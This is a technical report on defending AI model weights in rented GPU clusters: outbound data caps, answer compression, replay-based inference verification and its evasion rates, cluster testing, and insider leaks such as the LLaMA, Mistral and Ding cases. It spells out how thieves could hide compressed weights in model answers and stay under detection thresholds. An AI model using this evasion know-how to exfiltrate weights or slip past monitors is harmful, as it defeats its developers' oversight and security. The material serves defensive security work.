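In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues require hardware to enforce the cap on outbound data at the edge of each weight enclave, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. An intruder who gains administrator rights on a switch can remove a limit set in its software. Under the draft, this approach also requires the weights to be much larger than the output that has to leave. Otherwise, developers need other controls. Thiergart and colleagues let developers choose the size of the cap, which they should base on the size of the model and the attackers they expect.

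### How compressing the weights helps a thief

The ten-day estimate holds only if the thief sends the weights at full size. If the thief can first shrink them by a factor of 16, only 62.5 GB has to leave, which takes 15 hours at 100 GB a day. That is half the 125 GB lifetime limit in Greenblatt's most hopeful case, so even that limit would no longer guarantee that the weights can't be stolen.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate a thief's chances with two formulas:

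- Time in days = size of the weights × fraction that remains after compression ÷ usable outbound data per day
- Chance of success = (1 − p)^time, where p is the chance that the defender detects the theft on any one day

A thief can use only part of the cap to move weights. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender checks whether outgoing traffic looks like normal answers, so the thief has to hide the weights inside answers, where they can make up at most about a tenth of the data. With a cap of 100 GB a day, a thief who used every answer could take about 10 GB of weights a day.

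At that rate, the full 1 TB takes 100 days. If p is 1%, the thief's chance of success is 0.99^100, or 37%. If the weights are 16 times smaller, the theft takes 6.25 days and the chance of success rises to 94%.

These percentages depend heavily on p, which is a guess:

| Chance of detection per day | Success over 100 days | Success over 6.25 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Brown and colleagues' own value) | 90% | 99% |
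| 1% | 37% | 94% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 73% |

If B's monitoring is very weak, the thief will probably succeed with or without compression. The formula also assumes that p stays the same however much the thief sends, which Brown and colleagues list as a limitation. In practice, a faster theft is probably easier to notice, and so is the computing needed to compress the weights on B's servers.

### What the compression tests showed

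Developers compress models to run them on fewer GPUs, but the compressed models have to work immediately and at full speed. A thief can compress a model further, because they can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues tested this by compressing two small public models from the Qwen2 family much further than usual, retraining each one briefly, and measuring its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

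| Model | Bits per parameter | Times smaller than the original | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5% |

The paper's claim of 16-fold compression with little loss is based on the smaller model, which was compressed to 1.15 bits, or closer to 14-fold. The larger model lost 22 points under milder compression. Part of that loss may be due to less retraining, since Brown and colleagues used 50 million tokens for the larger model and a billion for the smaller one.

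They nevertheless suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, perhaps 160 times for Llama-3-70B. This is an extrapolation, because they measured how close that model's compressed weights stayed to the originals but never ran the compressed model to see whether it still worked. Their result therefore doesn't demonstrate 160-fold compression of a leading model, and even 16-fold is a cautious planning assumption.

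How much the file can shrink also depends on how B stores its weights. If B already uses 8 bits per parameter, reducing them to 1.15 bits makes the file only seven times smaller. The 1 TB model becomes 144 GB, which takes about 35 hours to transfer out at 100 GB a day.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences that change the weights themselves:

- Extra training can make the weights harder to compress, but it raised the cost to the thief by only 3% to 10%.
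- The developer can keep rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. The researchers found a way to undo this for one layer of a small model, though recovering the whole model proved much harder.
- A hidden label in the weights can record when and where a copy was made. The label survived further training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose.

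They favour the label because it is cheap. It would help B trace a stolen copy and learn how it was taken, but it would not slow the theft.

### Compressing the answers

If B's customers receive 1 TB of answers a day, a cap of 100 GB a day is too low. A cap high enough to let those answers through could also let the whole model out in one day, so B needs to make the answers smaller.

Redwood Research proposed using a second, weaker model that B would not mind losing. B runs this model on both sides of the cap:

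1. The servers outside the cap receive a customer's question and pass it in.
2. The large model, which exists only inside, writes the answer.
3. The weak model inside predicts each token of the answer in turn, and a program encodes the answer using those predictions. A token with a predicted probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,000 costs about ten.
4. The encoded answer crosses the cap.
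5. The weak model outside makes the same predictions, which lets the outer servers recover the exact text and send it to the customer.

This method, called arithmetic coding, works well when the weak model's output closely resembles the large model's, because most tokens are then easy to predict. The question doesn't count toward the cap, since the outer servers already have it.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, measured how far chatbot answers can be compressed. A general-purpose small model compressed answers from real conversations to 0.18 of their original size. Versions of the model adapted to particular topics, such as programming or fiction, reached 0.09. When a program chose the version from the customer's question alone, the result was 0.10.

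If B accepts changes to the wording, the text can be compressed further. The researchers had the large model rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible, then compressed the rewritten solutions. The best setting achieved a compression ratio of 0.034.

Their most extreme method sends only ten bits per answer. A small model drafts an answer and writes ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model replies to each with one bit. The same small model can also run on the large model's side of the data limit to reproduce the questions, so only the ten replies have to leave.

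The next table shows what these ratios would mean for B's 1 TB of daily answers if it set the cap at exactly the amount they need:

| How B sends its answers | Ratio | Cap per day | Time for the full weights | Time for weights 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 1 | 1 TB | 1 day | 1.5 hours |
| General small model | 0.18 | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 8 hours |
| Small model adapted to the topic | 0.09 | 90 GB | 11 days | 17 hours |
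| Rewritten briefly, then compressed | 0.034 | 34 GB | 29 days | 1.8 days |
| Ten yes-or-no replies | About 0.001 | 1 GB | 2.7 years | 2 months |

The method in the last row is far from practical. On easier tests, the ten replies helped the small model correct 23% to 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and a larger model had got right. On harder tests, the range was 7% to 38%. Much of the gain came from the small model checking its own work. On a set of primary-school maths problems, it corrected 19% when it answered its own questions and 23% with the larger model's replies. The larger model could also see the correct solution while replying, which it could not do in a real service.

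Exact compression is closer to practical use, but Rinberg and colleagues warn that both copies of the weak model must produce identical predictions, and GPUs do not always round numbers the same way. One small difference can garble the rest of an answer. B would have to test for this on its own hardware and keep enough room under the cap to resend garbled answers.

### Checking answers by replaying them

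A thief who hides weights inside a model's answers can keep stealing them without exceeding the cap on outgoing data until someone notices. A defender can look for hidden data by rerunning the same questions on a trusted server and comparing the answers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this. B records every question and answer, together with the seed, a number that determines the model's random choices. A separate verification server then replays a random sample. With the same seed, the model should choose almost the same tokens, so an altered answer stands out. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it because the server can process all its tokens at once.

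Even untampered answers sometimes differ from their replays because of rounding. In experiments, rounding could change which token was chosen at about 2% of positions. A thief can hide data in this normal variation, so replaying answers limits the leak but doesn't eliminate it.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models tested, the researchers calculated that less than 0.5% of the answers' information could carry hidden data past the check. This would slow a theft by a factor of at least 200. In their example of a service with a 1 TB model and about 1 TB of traffic a day, a thief could take the weights in one day without the check, but would need more than 200 days with it. Taking weights 16 times smaller would still require about two weeks.

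The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100, but its list of contributions gives 1 in 10,000. If these rates apply to each token, an honest 500-token answer would contain about five false alarms at the higher rate, while only about one such answer in twenty would contain any at the lower rate.

The bound also holds only if the intruder cannot control the verification server, alter the logs, predict which answers B will check or signal in some other way, such as through the timing of messages. B should therefore run the verification server on separate equipment from the service, with different administrators.

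Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, deal with a question the earlier paper left open: when the differences add up to an alarm. Their monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

A is 1 if the answer differs from its replay in a way that rounding rarely explains, and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers differ in this way, and λ sets how strongly each answer changes the score. With q at 20% and λ at 2, a suspicious answer (A = 1) multiplies the score by 2.6 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.6. On honest traffic, these factors average 1. If tampering made 60% of answers suspicious, the score would typically pass 200 after about 14 answers.

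The real monitor averages seven such scores and raises the alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic ever triggers it is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This guarantee holds only while the questions, model and software resemble those that B used to estimate q. B would have to recalibrate the monitor after changing any of them.

The researchers tested it on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting. They considered an attacker who did not know the seed and a stronger one who did and could imitate normal differences more closely by leaking less data per token.

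| Model | Attacker without the seed: detected (median answers needed) | Attacker with the seed: detected at about 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% (6) | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 100% (10) | 0%, 0%, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% (9) | 6%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% (14) | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The monitor raised no false alarms on honest streams. The researchers also tried an alarm triggered by the first token that the 2025 method classed as dangerous. It went off on 98% to 100% of honest streams and missed every attacker without the seed. The 2025 paper gave no rule for turning its token scores into an alarm, so this result is evidence against one simple way of using the scores, but not against the limit on leaks.

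Keeping the seed secret therefore matters a great deal. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker that the monitor never caught leaked up to 0.03 bits per token. If a thief could leak at that rate across all of B's 1 TB of daily answers, about 1.8 GB of weights would leave each day. Stealing the full model would take a year and a half, but stealing weights 16 times smaller would take only 34 days. A monitor that ran for longer than 250 answers might catch some of these leaks, but not a leak that stays within the estimated rate for honest traffic.

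All of these models are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, co-wrote both replay papers and the study of answer compression, so at least one AI developer has a practical interest in the methods.

### Images, video and agents

A cap on outgoing data works best for text. Brown and colleagues estimated how much data a user might receive each day from services that also produce images, speech or video. The table applies their formula to a 3.6 TB model, using their upper estimates that the thief controls 200,000 accounts out of 100 million daily users and that a tenth of the data can carry weights.

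| What each account receives per day | Time for the full weights | Time for weights 32 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| The same plus one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding video raises traffic to almost 40,000 times that of text alone, and any cap high enough to allow it would leave B little time to react.

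One solution is for the language model to send only a short text description or script through the capped connection, and for less sensitive models outside to turn it into images or speech. This does not help if B wants to protect a model that generates video itself.

Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, also raise traffic because they generate far more text than chatbots, but the customer needs only a small part of it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave and sending combined results instead of raw ones. The protected model could also send out only a plan, which weaker models outside would carry out. Redwood Research points out that if a service generates several answers and picks the best, the rejected ones can stay inside.

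Researchers who use the model heavily can work on servers next to the cluster, with a second cap on the data leaving those servers. An agent that operates a customer's computer is harder to accommodate because it must send out a stream of small commands throughout the task.

### Small files and secrets

A cap on outgoing data protects only large files. At a cap of 100 GB a day, an attacker could copy out B's private 20 GB model in under five hours. A 100 MB file of changes that adapts a public model to B's business would take less than two minutes.

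A 256-bit encryption key fits into almost any message. Even at the 0.03 bits per token that the monitor missed, leaking the key would take only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that leaks this slow could still carry small secrets.

If B keeps an encrypted copy of the weights outside the cap, for example in a cloud storage service, a leaked key can give a thief the whole model, as with the drives that travel between enclaves. B should therefore use different keys for copies inside and outside the cap, and never load the outside key onto a server that answers customers.

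An intruder may also leave the weights in place and either use the model on B's servers or collect its answers to train an imitation. Neither requires much outbound data.

### Where to place the cap

The limit has to apply to all data leaving the group of machines that can read the weights in plaintext, and none of those machines should control it. A limit enforced by a server's operating system fails once an intruder gains administrator access to that server. A limit enforced by a network switch is stronger, but anyone who takes over the management network may be able to remove it.

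A slow cable is harder to tamper with remotely than a software limit. A 10-megabit-per-second link can carry at most 108 GB a day, whatever software runs on either side. Redwood Research recommends such a link, with several independent meters that each receive a copy of the signal through an optical splitter. Some of the meters could be made with a different manufacturing process, in case the usual chips contain a hidden flaw. All of the meters can be very simple devices with a display and no network connection.

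Questions, software and new models can enter through a separate, faster data diode. On an ordinary connection, the confirmations sent back for incoming data would use up the cap and give a thief another place to hide data.

The meters should count everything on the cable, including message headers. In one of Redwood Research's examples, a message carries ten new tokens for each of 128 customers, which compress to about 100 bits. Standard internet headers would add at least 320 bits. B can design a more compact format for this link and check that the remaining header fields contain only the values they should.

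Every other way out, including logs, backups and remote administration, has to count toward the same total. The storage where a training program saves its progress belongs inside the capped boundary, because each save to a shared service outside it would send out a full copy of the weights.

B rents its servers, so it has to arrange all this with the provider, which runs the switches. A cap on the frontend network alone would leave the storage, backend and management networks open. If the provider cannot limit all four, B can still slow down an intruder who sends data straight to the internet, but not one who first moves the weights to a neighbour's server.

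Separate caps on each server are not enough either. Rinberg and colleagues warn of a thief who takes over 10,000 servers and sends a different piece of the model from each. With a cap of 100 GB a day per server, the thief could send 1 TB in less than a minute and a half. Similarly, if ten sites hold the same model and each has a cap of 100 GB a day, a thief could take 1 TB in one day. B should set one total for the model and divide it among all the places that hold a copy.

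### Leaving room for busy hours

Customers ask more questions at some hours than at others. Suppose B's compressed answers average 60 GB a day but leave three times as fast in the busiest hour. A simple rate limit has to allow for that hour, so it permits 180 GB over a full day. A thief could use the spare 120 GB without delaying any customer, and could take the full weights in about eight days, or weights 16 times smaller in half a day.

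A second limit, on the daily total, removes most of this unused capacity. If B keeps the high rate for busy hours but stops all traffic after 72 GB in a day, the thief can take only 12 GB a day. Stealing the full weights then takes 83 days, and stealing the smaller ones takes five. To go faster, the thief would have to displace real answers, and customers would soon complain.

B can work backwards from the time it needs to detect and stop an intruder:

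Unused room per day = size of the weights × fraction that remains after compression ÷ days needed to respond

If B needs a week to respond and the thief can shrink the weights by a factor of 32, the ratio Brown and colleagues used in their estimate, B's daily limit should leave no more than 4.5 GB unused. That puts the limit only 7% above B's average of 60 GB a day. If a tenth of the data in real answers can carry weights, the thief could also hide up to 6 GB a day there, which would cut the week to about three days. To keep the full week, B has to replay answers as well as limit the total.

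With such a small margin, B will reach the limit on some ordinary days. It can then delay less urgent answers or pass questions to a weaker model that the limit doesn't cover. Staff will be tempted to raise the limit instead. If they can do this remotely, an intruder with a stolen staff account can too, so changing the limit should require two people to go to the device.

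## Testing a cluster before loading weights onto it

Suppose tenant B rents four eight-GPU servers from a new provider, enough to run two copies of its 1 TB model. Until the weights arrive, a fault in the cluster can only delay B. B should test the cluster with harmless data and keep the decryption key for the real weights on its own premises until the cluster passes.

| Step | Who supplies the evidence | Result that passes | Response to a failure |
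|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get written permission to test, and records of firmware, switch settings and staff access | Provider | The records cover all four servers and match what B finds later | Do not start |
| 2. Compare installed software with the oldest safe versions | B | Nothing is older than the minimum | The provider or B updates it; B repeats the audit |
| 3. From each server, look for other tenants' machines and storage, management logins, the RShim link and NVLink connections to other tenants' GPUs | B | B finds only what belongs to it | Stop at the first foreign name, report it, retest after the repair |
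| 4. Leave marker data on one server, which the provider cleans and hands to a second account that B owns | B | No marker is left | The provider cleans all four servers again and explains the gap |
| 5. From the second account, try to reach markers in the first | B | No marker comes back | Repair and retest; leave the provider if one mistake was enough |
| 6. Try to send out dummy files the size of the model | B | The transfer stops at the cap and an alarm arrives in the agreed time | Repair the cap or the alarm first |
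| 7. Review the shared systems that B cannot enter | Independent assessor | No open finding could lead to B's servers | The assessor confirms the repair |
| 8. Release a test key, then the real one | B's key service | Approved servers get the key; a deliberately altered one does not | Keep the real key back |

Steps 2 and 3 are quick. Nanos and colleagues say their software audit takes a few minutes, while their full reliability tests take a few days and need at least four servers. B can run the isolation tests in the same week as its performance tests.

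After a repair, B should try to reach the same target by a different route. One provider in the SemiAnalysis tests fixed what a dashboard displayed, but the key behind the dashboard could still read every tenant's logs, so repeating the original check would have produced a false pass.

### Records that only the provider can show

B cannot log in to the switches, and it should not be able to log in to the BMCs. For these it needs the provider's records:

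- For firmware, B needs a list of every device in the four servers that has its own firmware, with the version, the fingerprint and the method of the last check. The cleaning record for each server belongs here too.
- For the switches, B needs the virtual network or partition assigned to each port its servers use, and a count of the other ports in the same one. On an Ethernet backend with one port per GPU, B has 32 ports to check.
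- For staff access, B needs to know who can open its servers, BMCs and logs, including employees of subcontractors.

NVIDIA's (2026) requirements for cloud companies that supply it with GPU capacity include definitions that B could copy into its contract. "Auditable" means that the provider keeps searchable records of who did what, to which target, when and with what result. "Break-glass access" is emergency access for one identified person. It expires automatically, and the provider reviews it soon afterwards.

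B can test the access records as well as read them. It could ask a manager at the provider to have an employee access one of the BMCs during the week without telling B when. If the log does not show who accessed the BMC and when, it would not show a thief's access either.

B should also find out whose servers it is renting. In their 2025 tests, Nanos and colleagues looked up who owned the IP addresses of rented machines and found that many machines from smaller providers were at Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon's AWS. A reseller may have no switch or firmware records, so B needs to get them from the company that runs the equipment.

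### Version checks from inside the servers

SemiAnalysis offers a free program that compares a cluster's software with a daily updated list of minimum safe versions. At one provider, it found version 29.1.3 of Docker Engine, which runs containers. That version predates 29.5.1, which fixes a flaw that could let a malicious container run code with administrator rights on the server. The program can check only what is visible to a customer, so the provider still has to report the versions on BMCs and switches.

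B should run the audit on all four servers, because results from one environment may not hold for another. Nanos and colleagues found very different results in two Azure environments.

The minimum versions change quickly. NVIDIA's support list for AI Enterprise 7.6 gives Container Toolkit 1.19.1 and data centre GPU driver 580.167.08. A contract that still names toolkit version 1.17.8, the safe minimum in July 2025, would allow a version with a known flaw. The contract should instead refer to the vendors' current security notices.

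If B uses confidential computing, it also has to check that NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists its combination of GPU, firmware, driver and confidential mode as supported. The matrix warns that servers with Hopper GPUs cannot return to firmware 1.7.1 or earlier once they have version 1.8.0, so B should try such an update on one server first.

Before B searches for other tenants' machines in step 3, it should confirm that the same tool can find B's own second server. A tool that does not work also finds nothing, which looks the same as a pass.

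### The two-tenant test

B can see from its own account whether it can reach other tenants, but not whether they can reach B. It also has no right to open another customer's data to prove that it can. A second account solves both problems because B owns everything in both accounts. Nanos and colleagues proved their most serious finding this way, after the provider gave them a second tenant.

B can complete step 4 without a fifth server by asking the provider to move the fourth one into the second account, using the full procedure for transferring a server between unrelated tenants. Before the move, B writes markers to the server's local drives, main memory and GPU memory. Afterwards, it searches for them from the second account.

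For step 5, B places a different random string in each of these places in the first account:

- a file on the shared storage system
- a password stored in Kubernetes
- a line in a program's log
- a memory region that B's other servers can read over RDMA
- the name of a machine or project

B then tries to get each string from the second account over the frontend, storage and backend networks, the control plane and the monitoring service. Every string is different, so a leaked string shows B where the leak began. For example, if the log marker appears on the second account's dashboard, the monitoring service is at fault. B should swap the accounts and repeat the test, since a wrong setting may affect only one of them.

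The written permission should list the systems, methods and dates, and name someone at the provider who can stop the test. It should exclude attacks that could crash shared equipment. If B comes across a real customer's data, it should stop, record only what it needs to report the fault, and tell the provider the same day.

The provider can unintentionally weaken this test by putting the second account on separate switches or in another building. B would then be testing a separation that does not exist between it and its real neighbours. B should ask for a server on the same switches and storage system, and in the same rack if NVLink connects the whole rack. It should also check that the provider has not treated the two accounts as one customer with shared permissions.

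### Exfiltration tests

Control SC-7(10) in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue requires an organisation to prevent exfiltration and to conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. Gouvernement du Québec's *SC-07(10) Prévention de l’exfiltration* (2026) sets that frequency as once a year or after any significant change. Thiergart and colleagues include the control in their SL5 draft but set no frequency.

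The test files have to be as large as the data a thief would take. A 10 MB file would pass under any practical cap and might not trigger an alarm, so the test would show nothing about a theft of 1 TB. B could use three files:

| Dummy file | What it tests |
|---|---|
| 1 TB of random data | Whether the cap stops the full model |
| 62.5 GB of random data | Whether anyone notices a model compressed 16 times |
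| A public model in B's own file format | Whether monitoring tools recognise weights |

B sends each file to a machine it owns outside the cluster and counts the bytes that arrive. It then tries every other route out of the cluster, including the storage service, exported logs and the second tenant account.

Suppose B has set the 72 GB daily limit from the earlier example. The transfer of the 1 TB file should stop after 72 GB. The 62.5 GB file fits under the limit because no customers are using any of the allowance yet, so only an alarm can catch it. B should keep the limit close to zero until the service opens. Once customers arrive, it should test again with a few gigabytes a day, which is closer to what a careful thief would do.

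If B has no cap, the test measures how much a thief could take before anyone reacts. If the alarm takes ten minutes, a thief could take 750 GB at 10 gigabits per second. The alarm also has to reach someone who can cut the connection, so B should run one test that only a manager on each side knows about.

### What assessors and certificates add

B cannot collect some evidence even if the provider cooperates. The provider cannot show B other tenants' switch settings without breaking its promises to those tenants, and B cannot attack the shared management network without putting them at risk. An independent assessor can examine both under a duty of confidentiality. The assessor can also read a BMC's storage directly and check who can open the racks.

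Under NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), an independent party checks both the plan for the security tests and the evidence they produced, and must receive enough information to do so or have the authority to obtain it. NIST lists design documents, source code and administrators' manuals as useful for penetration tests, in which experts try to get past the defences. An assessor who gets only a customer's login would largely repeat B's own tests.

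Few tenants with four servers can afford all this. B can instead ask for a recent report that an assessor wrote for a larger customer, then check its date, its scope and which findings are still open.

A provider may offer a general certificate instead. In a SOC 2 report, an auditor gives an opinion on a company's security controls, either on one date (Type I) or over a period (Type II). ISO 27001 certifies how a company manages information security. Nanos and colleagues called either one "the absolute lowest bar for proving a formal security process exists".

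Neither requires anyone to try to cross from one tenant to another. For example, an auditor might confirm that the provider reviews its network settings every quarter, even though one port has been misconfigured since the last review. B should still read the SOC 2 report, because it describes which systems the auditor covered and any exceptions. If the report leaves out the GPU clusters, it provides no evidence about B's servers.

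Government approvals can have similar gaps. FedRAMP, the American programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, includes SC-7(10) only at its High level, according to a list by Cloudaware, so a provider approved at a lower level may never have run an exfiltration test.

NVIDIA's test suite for AI clouds, AI Cloud Ready, is closer to what B needs, but providers grade themselves on requirements that have no clear test, and a review follows. NVIDIA's *Kubernetes As a Service (KaaS) Requirements* calls for each tenant to have separate control plane machines outside its own network, but lists the test for this as "TBD". B should ask which requirements the provider tested and which it graded itself on.

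Passing all eight steps is much stronger evidence than any of these documents. It shows that B's servers had none of the known flaws the audit covers, and that none of the routes B tried crossed the boundary on the day of the test. It does not rule out unpublished flaws, dishonest staff or mistakes on servers B did not test from.

A two-tenant test can easily miss a misconfigured server. Suppose one in 20 of the provider's other servers has a wrong setting that gives it a path to B. A test from one randomly chosen server has a 5% chance of finding the fault. An assessor who compares every port's settings with the provider's tenant list would probably find it.

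### Patching and repeat tests

A result from step 2 can go out of date overnight. Evidence published by SemiAnalysis suggests that GPU cloud providers have been slow to react. In tests that ended in mid-September 2025, two months after NVIDIA fixed the NVIDIAScape flaw, the container escape still worked at more than a dozen providers. It still worked at several in 2026, when providers still typically updated monthly or less often.

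Providers responded faster when someone reported a fault to them directly. Nanos and colleagues set a 90-day deadline for repairs, and no provider exceeded it. The repairs they describe took between a week and a few months. These providers wanted a good rating, and SemiAnalysis told customers and investors about some that responded slowly. An ordinary tenant has less influence, so it needs deadlines in its contract.

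B could ask for a 72-hour deadline for fixing any flaw that lets one tenant reach another, counted from public disclosure until the last of its servers has the fix. NVIDIA defines mitigation as making a flaw harder to exploit and remediation as removing it. Turning off nested virtualization is a mitigation for Januscape, so it should not count as meeting the deadline. If the provider decides to leave a flaw in place temporarily, it should record the reason, the temporary protections and an end date. On bare metal, B has to meet the same deadline for the software it manages.

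AMD has started an early-notice programme like NVIDIA's after SemiAnalysis and several providers asked for one. NVIDIA also expects its suppliers to join the Kubernetes project's programme and install fixes before disclosure.

Security teams told Nanos and colleagues that such secrecy is losing its value, because if one AI model finds a flaw, everyone else who uses that model can probably find it too. Membership is still worth asking about, but a provider gains little from early notice if it then waits for its monthly update.

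B should repeat part of the acceptance test after each change:

| Change | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| New driver, kernel or container software | 2 and 3 |
| New or repaired server | 1 to 4 and 8, for that server |
| New switch settings or network software | 3, 5 and 6 |
| New storage, control plane or monitoring software | 2, 3, 5 and 6 |
| New subcontractor or administrator group | 1 |
| No known change | 2 and 3 every night; all steps once a year |

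The contract should require the provider to announce these changes, but B cannot rely on hearing about all of them. The nightly checks can catch some unannounced changes, such as a new switch setting that makes another tenant's machines visible.

By then the real weights are on the servers, so B has to respond faster than during the acceptance test. If the new path could reach a server that holds the weights, B should withdraw the key, unload the model and move its customers to another site before investigating.

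## How weights can be taken without breaking isolation

Even if tenant B's cluster has passed every test and every boundary works as intended, someone the boundaries let through can still take the model. B can also lose much of the model's value without losing the files.

| Route | What isolation still contributes | What B also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Partners with their own copy | Nothing once the copy has left | Ways to use the model without holding its files |
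| Employees and contractors | A limit on how much they can send out | Fewer people with read access; two-person approval |
| The owner of the infrastructure | Protection from its remote administrators, if B uses confidential computing | Guarded servers and a precise contract |
| Suppliers | Fewer ways for an implant to send data out | Checks before installation |
| AI agents with permission to be inside | A limit on what each agent can reach | Narrow permissions; human approval |
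| The model's answers | Almost nothing | Limits on what the service reveals; detection across accounts |
| What people know | Protection for code and documents | Division of knowledge among teams |

### Partners who hold a copy

In February 2023 Meta gave researchers it had individually approved access to its language model LLaMA, including the weights. CyberScoop reported that a download link then appeared on the message board 4chan, and copies soon spread through file-sharing networks. The leak did not require a break-in at Meta, because approved researchers could already obtain a complete copy. According to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I.* (2023), Meta said it would continue its open research practices.

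The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, as quoted in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4 performance*. RAND bases its count of at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, on these two cases.

The Mistral copy was quantised, meaning it stored each parameter in fewer bits, but it was still useful. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes early user tests in which it mostly matched or beat Mistral's best open model. The copy also contained a watermark, or hidden label, which did not prevent the leak.

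B's isolation cannot protect a copy on a partner's computer, so B should avoid handing out copies. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require unrestricted read access to all its weights. A partner can send questions to B's servers, or supply training data and let B do the fine-tuning. If a partner has to run the model on its own equipment, B can release the decryption key only to a confidential VM there, so that the partner's staff can use the model without opening the files.

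### Employees who take secrets with ordinary tools

In the best documented insider theft at an AI company, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took confidential documents rather than model weights. The documents described Google's AI chips, the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, and its custom network cards.

The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, the engineer, Ding, uploaded more than 2,000 pages to his personal Google Cloud account while discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company. He later began founding his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

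A jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he was sentenced on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The case is therefore weak evidence about state espionage, though it is good evidence of what one employee can remove.

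An outbound cap would have done little to stop him. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about 6 MB, which could be sent in about seven seconds under B's limit of 72 GB a day. Diagrams would add to that, but probably not enough to matter. The destination was also a common business service, and a firewall rule that allows all traffic to a cloud provider allows traffic to an employee's private account as well as the company's.

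The cap is more useful against an employee who tries to send out 1 TB of weights. Permission to read the files does not include permission to raise the cap, so the employee faces the same delay as an outside intruder. B also has to stop people from carrying drives out of the building.

Personnel controls reduce some of the remaining risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed their controls for research secrets, but most apply equally to people with access to weights. At the third of their five levels, a company screens new employees and monitors its systems for unusual behaviour. At the fourth, it requires holidays and rotates duties, because others may notice irregularities when the usual operator is away.

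Badge records also need checking, because they show only that someone used a badge. NDTV Profit, citing the broadcaster KQED, says that Ding arranged for an intern to use his badge so that he would seem to be at the office while he was promoting his venture in China.

### Two-person approval and its limits

Two-person approval means that nobody can read or move the weights alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include such a rule for highly sensitive research at their fourth level. For weights, B could set it up as follows:

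1. An engineer asks to copy a named weight file to a named server and gives a reason.
2. A second person, who has no part in the work, sees the exact command and can refuse it.
3. Both sign the request with their own hardware keys.
4. The system carries out that command alone, records it, and then withdraws the permission.

This stops a single dishonest employee or an intruder with one employee's stolen credentials, but only if the second person really checks the request.

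Suppose B has 20 possible approvers, each with a 5% chance of signing a particular request without reading it. The chance that at least one of them would sign is 64%, and an engineer who knows the approvers well enough could choose that one. If the system picks the approver at random and a refusal ends the request, the chance of an unread approval falls to 5%. B should therefore not let engineers choose who approves their requests or take a refused request to someone else.

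Two-person approval can fail if the two people conspire or one pressures the other. An approver may also read a request carefully and still miss the harm in it, for example if a testing program contains a hidden function that copies the model. Anyone who administers the approval system may be able to add a false approver, so changes to that system also need approval from two people.

Approval also does not control what happens afterwards. Meta approved LLaMA's recipients case by case, and the weights still leaked. B is better protected if the approved action happens inside the cluster and leaves nobody with a copy.

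### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

B rents its servers, so the provider's staff can reach equipment that B's employees may never see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed weight theft, so the closest thing to a test case is an argument about what Anthropic had promised.

In late 2025 an outside critic publicly accused Anthropic of violating its own security policy, which then promised strong protection against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have their own interests in AI. The critic argued that if a senior executive at one of these three companies ordered a theft, that company's specialists would have almost unlimited physical access to servers with the weights in memory.

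The critic thought this unlikely, and guessed a 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. The main complaint was that the policy promised more than Anthropic could deliver.

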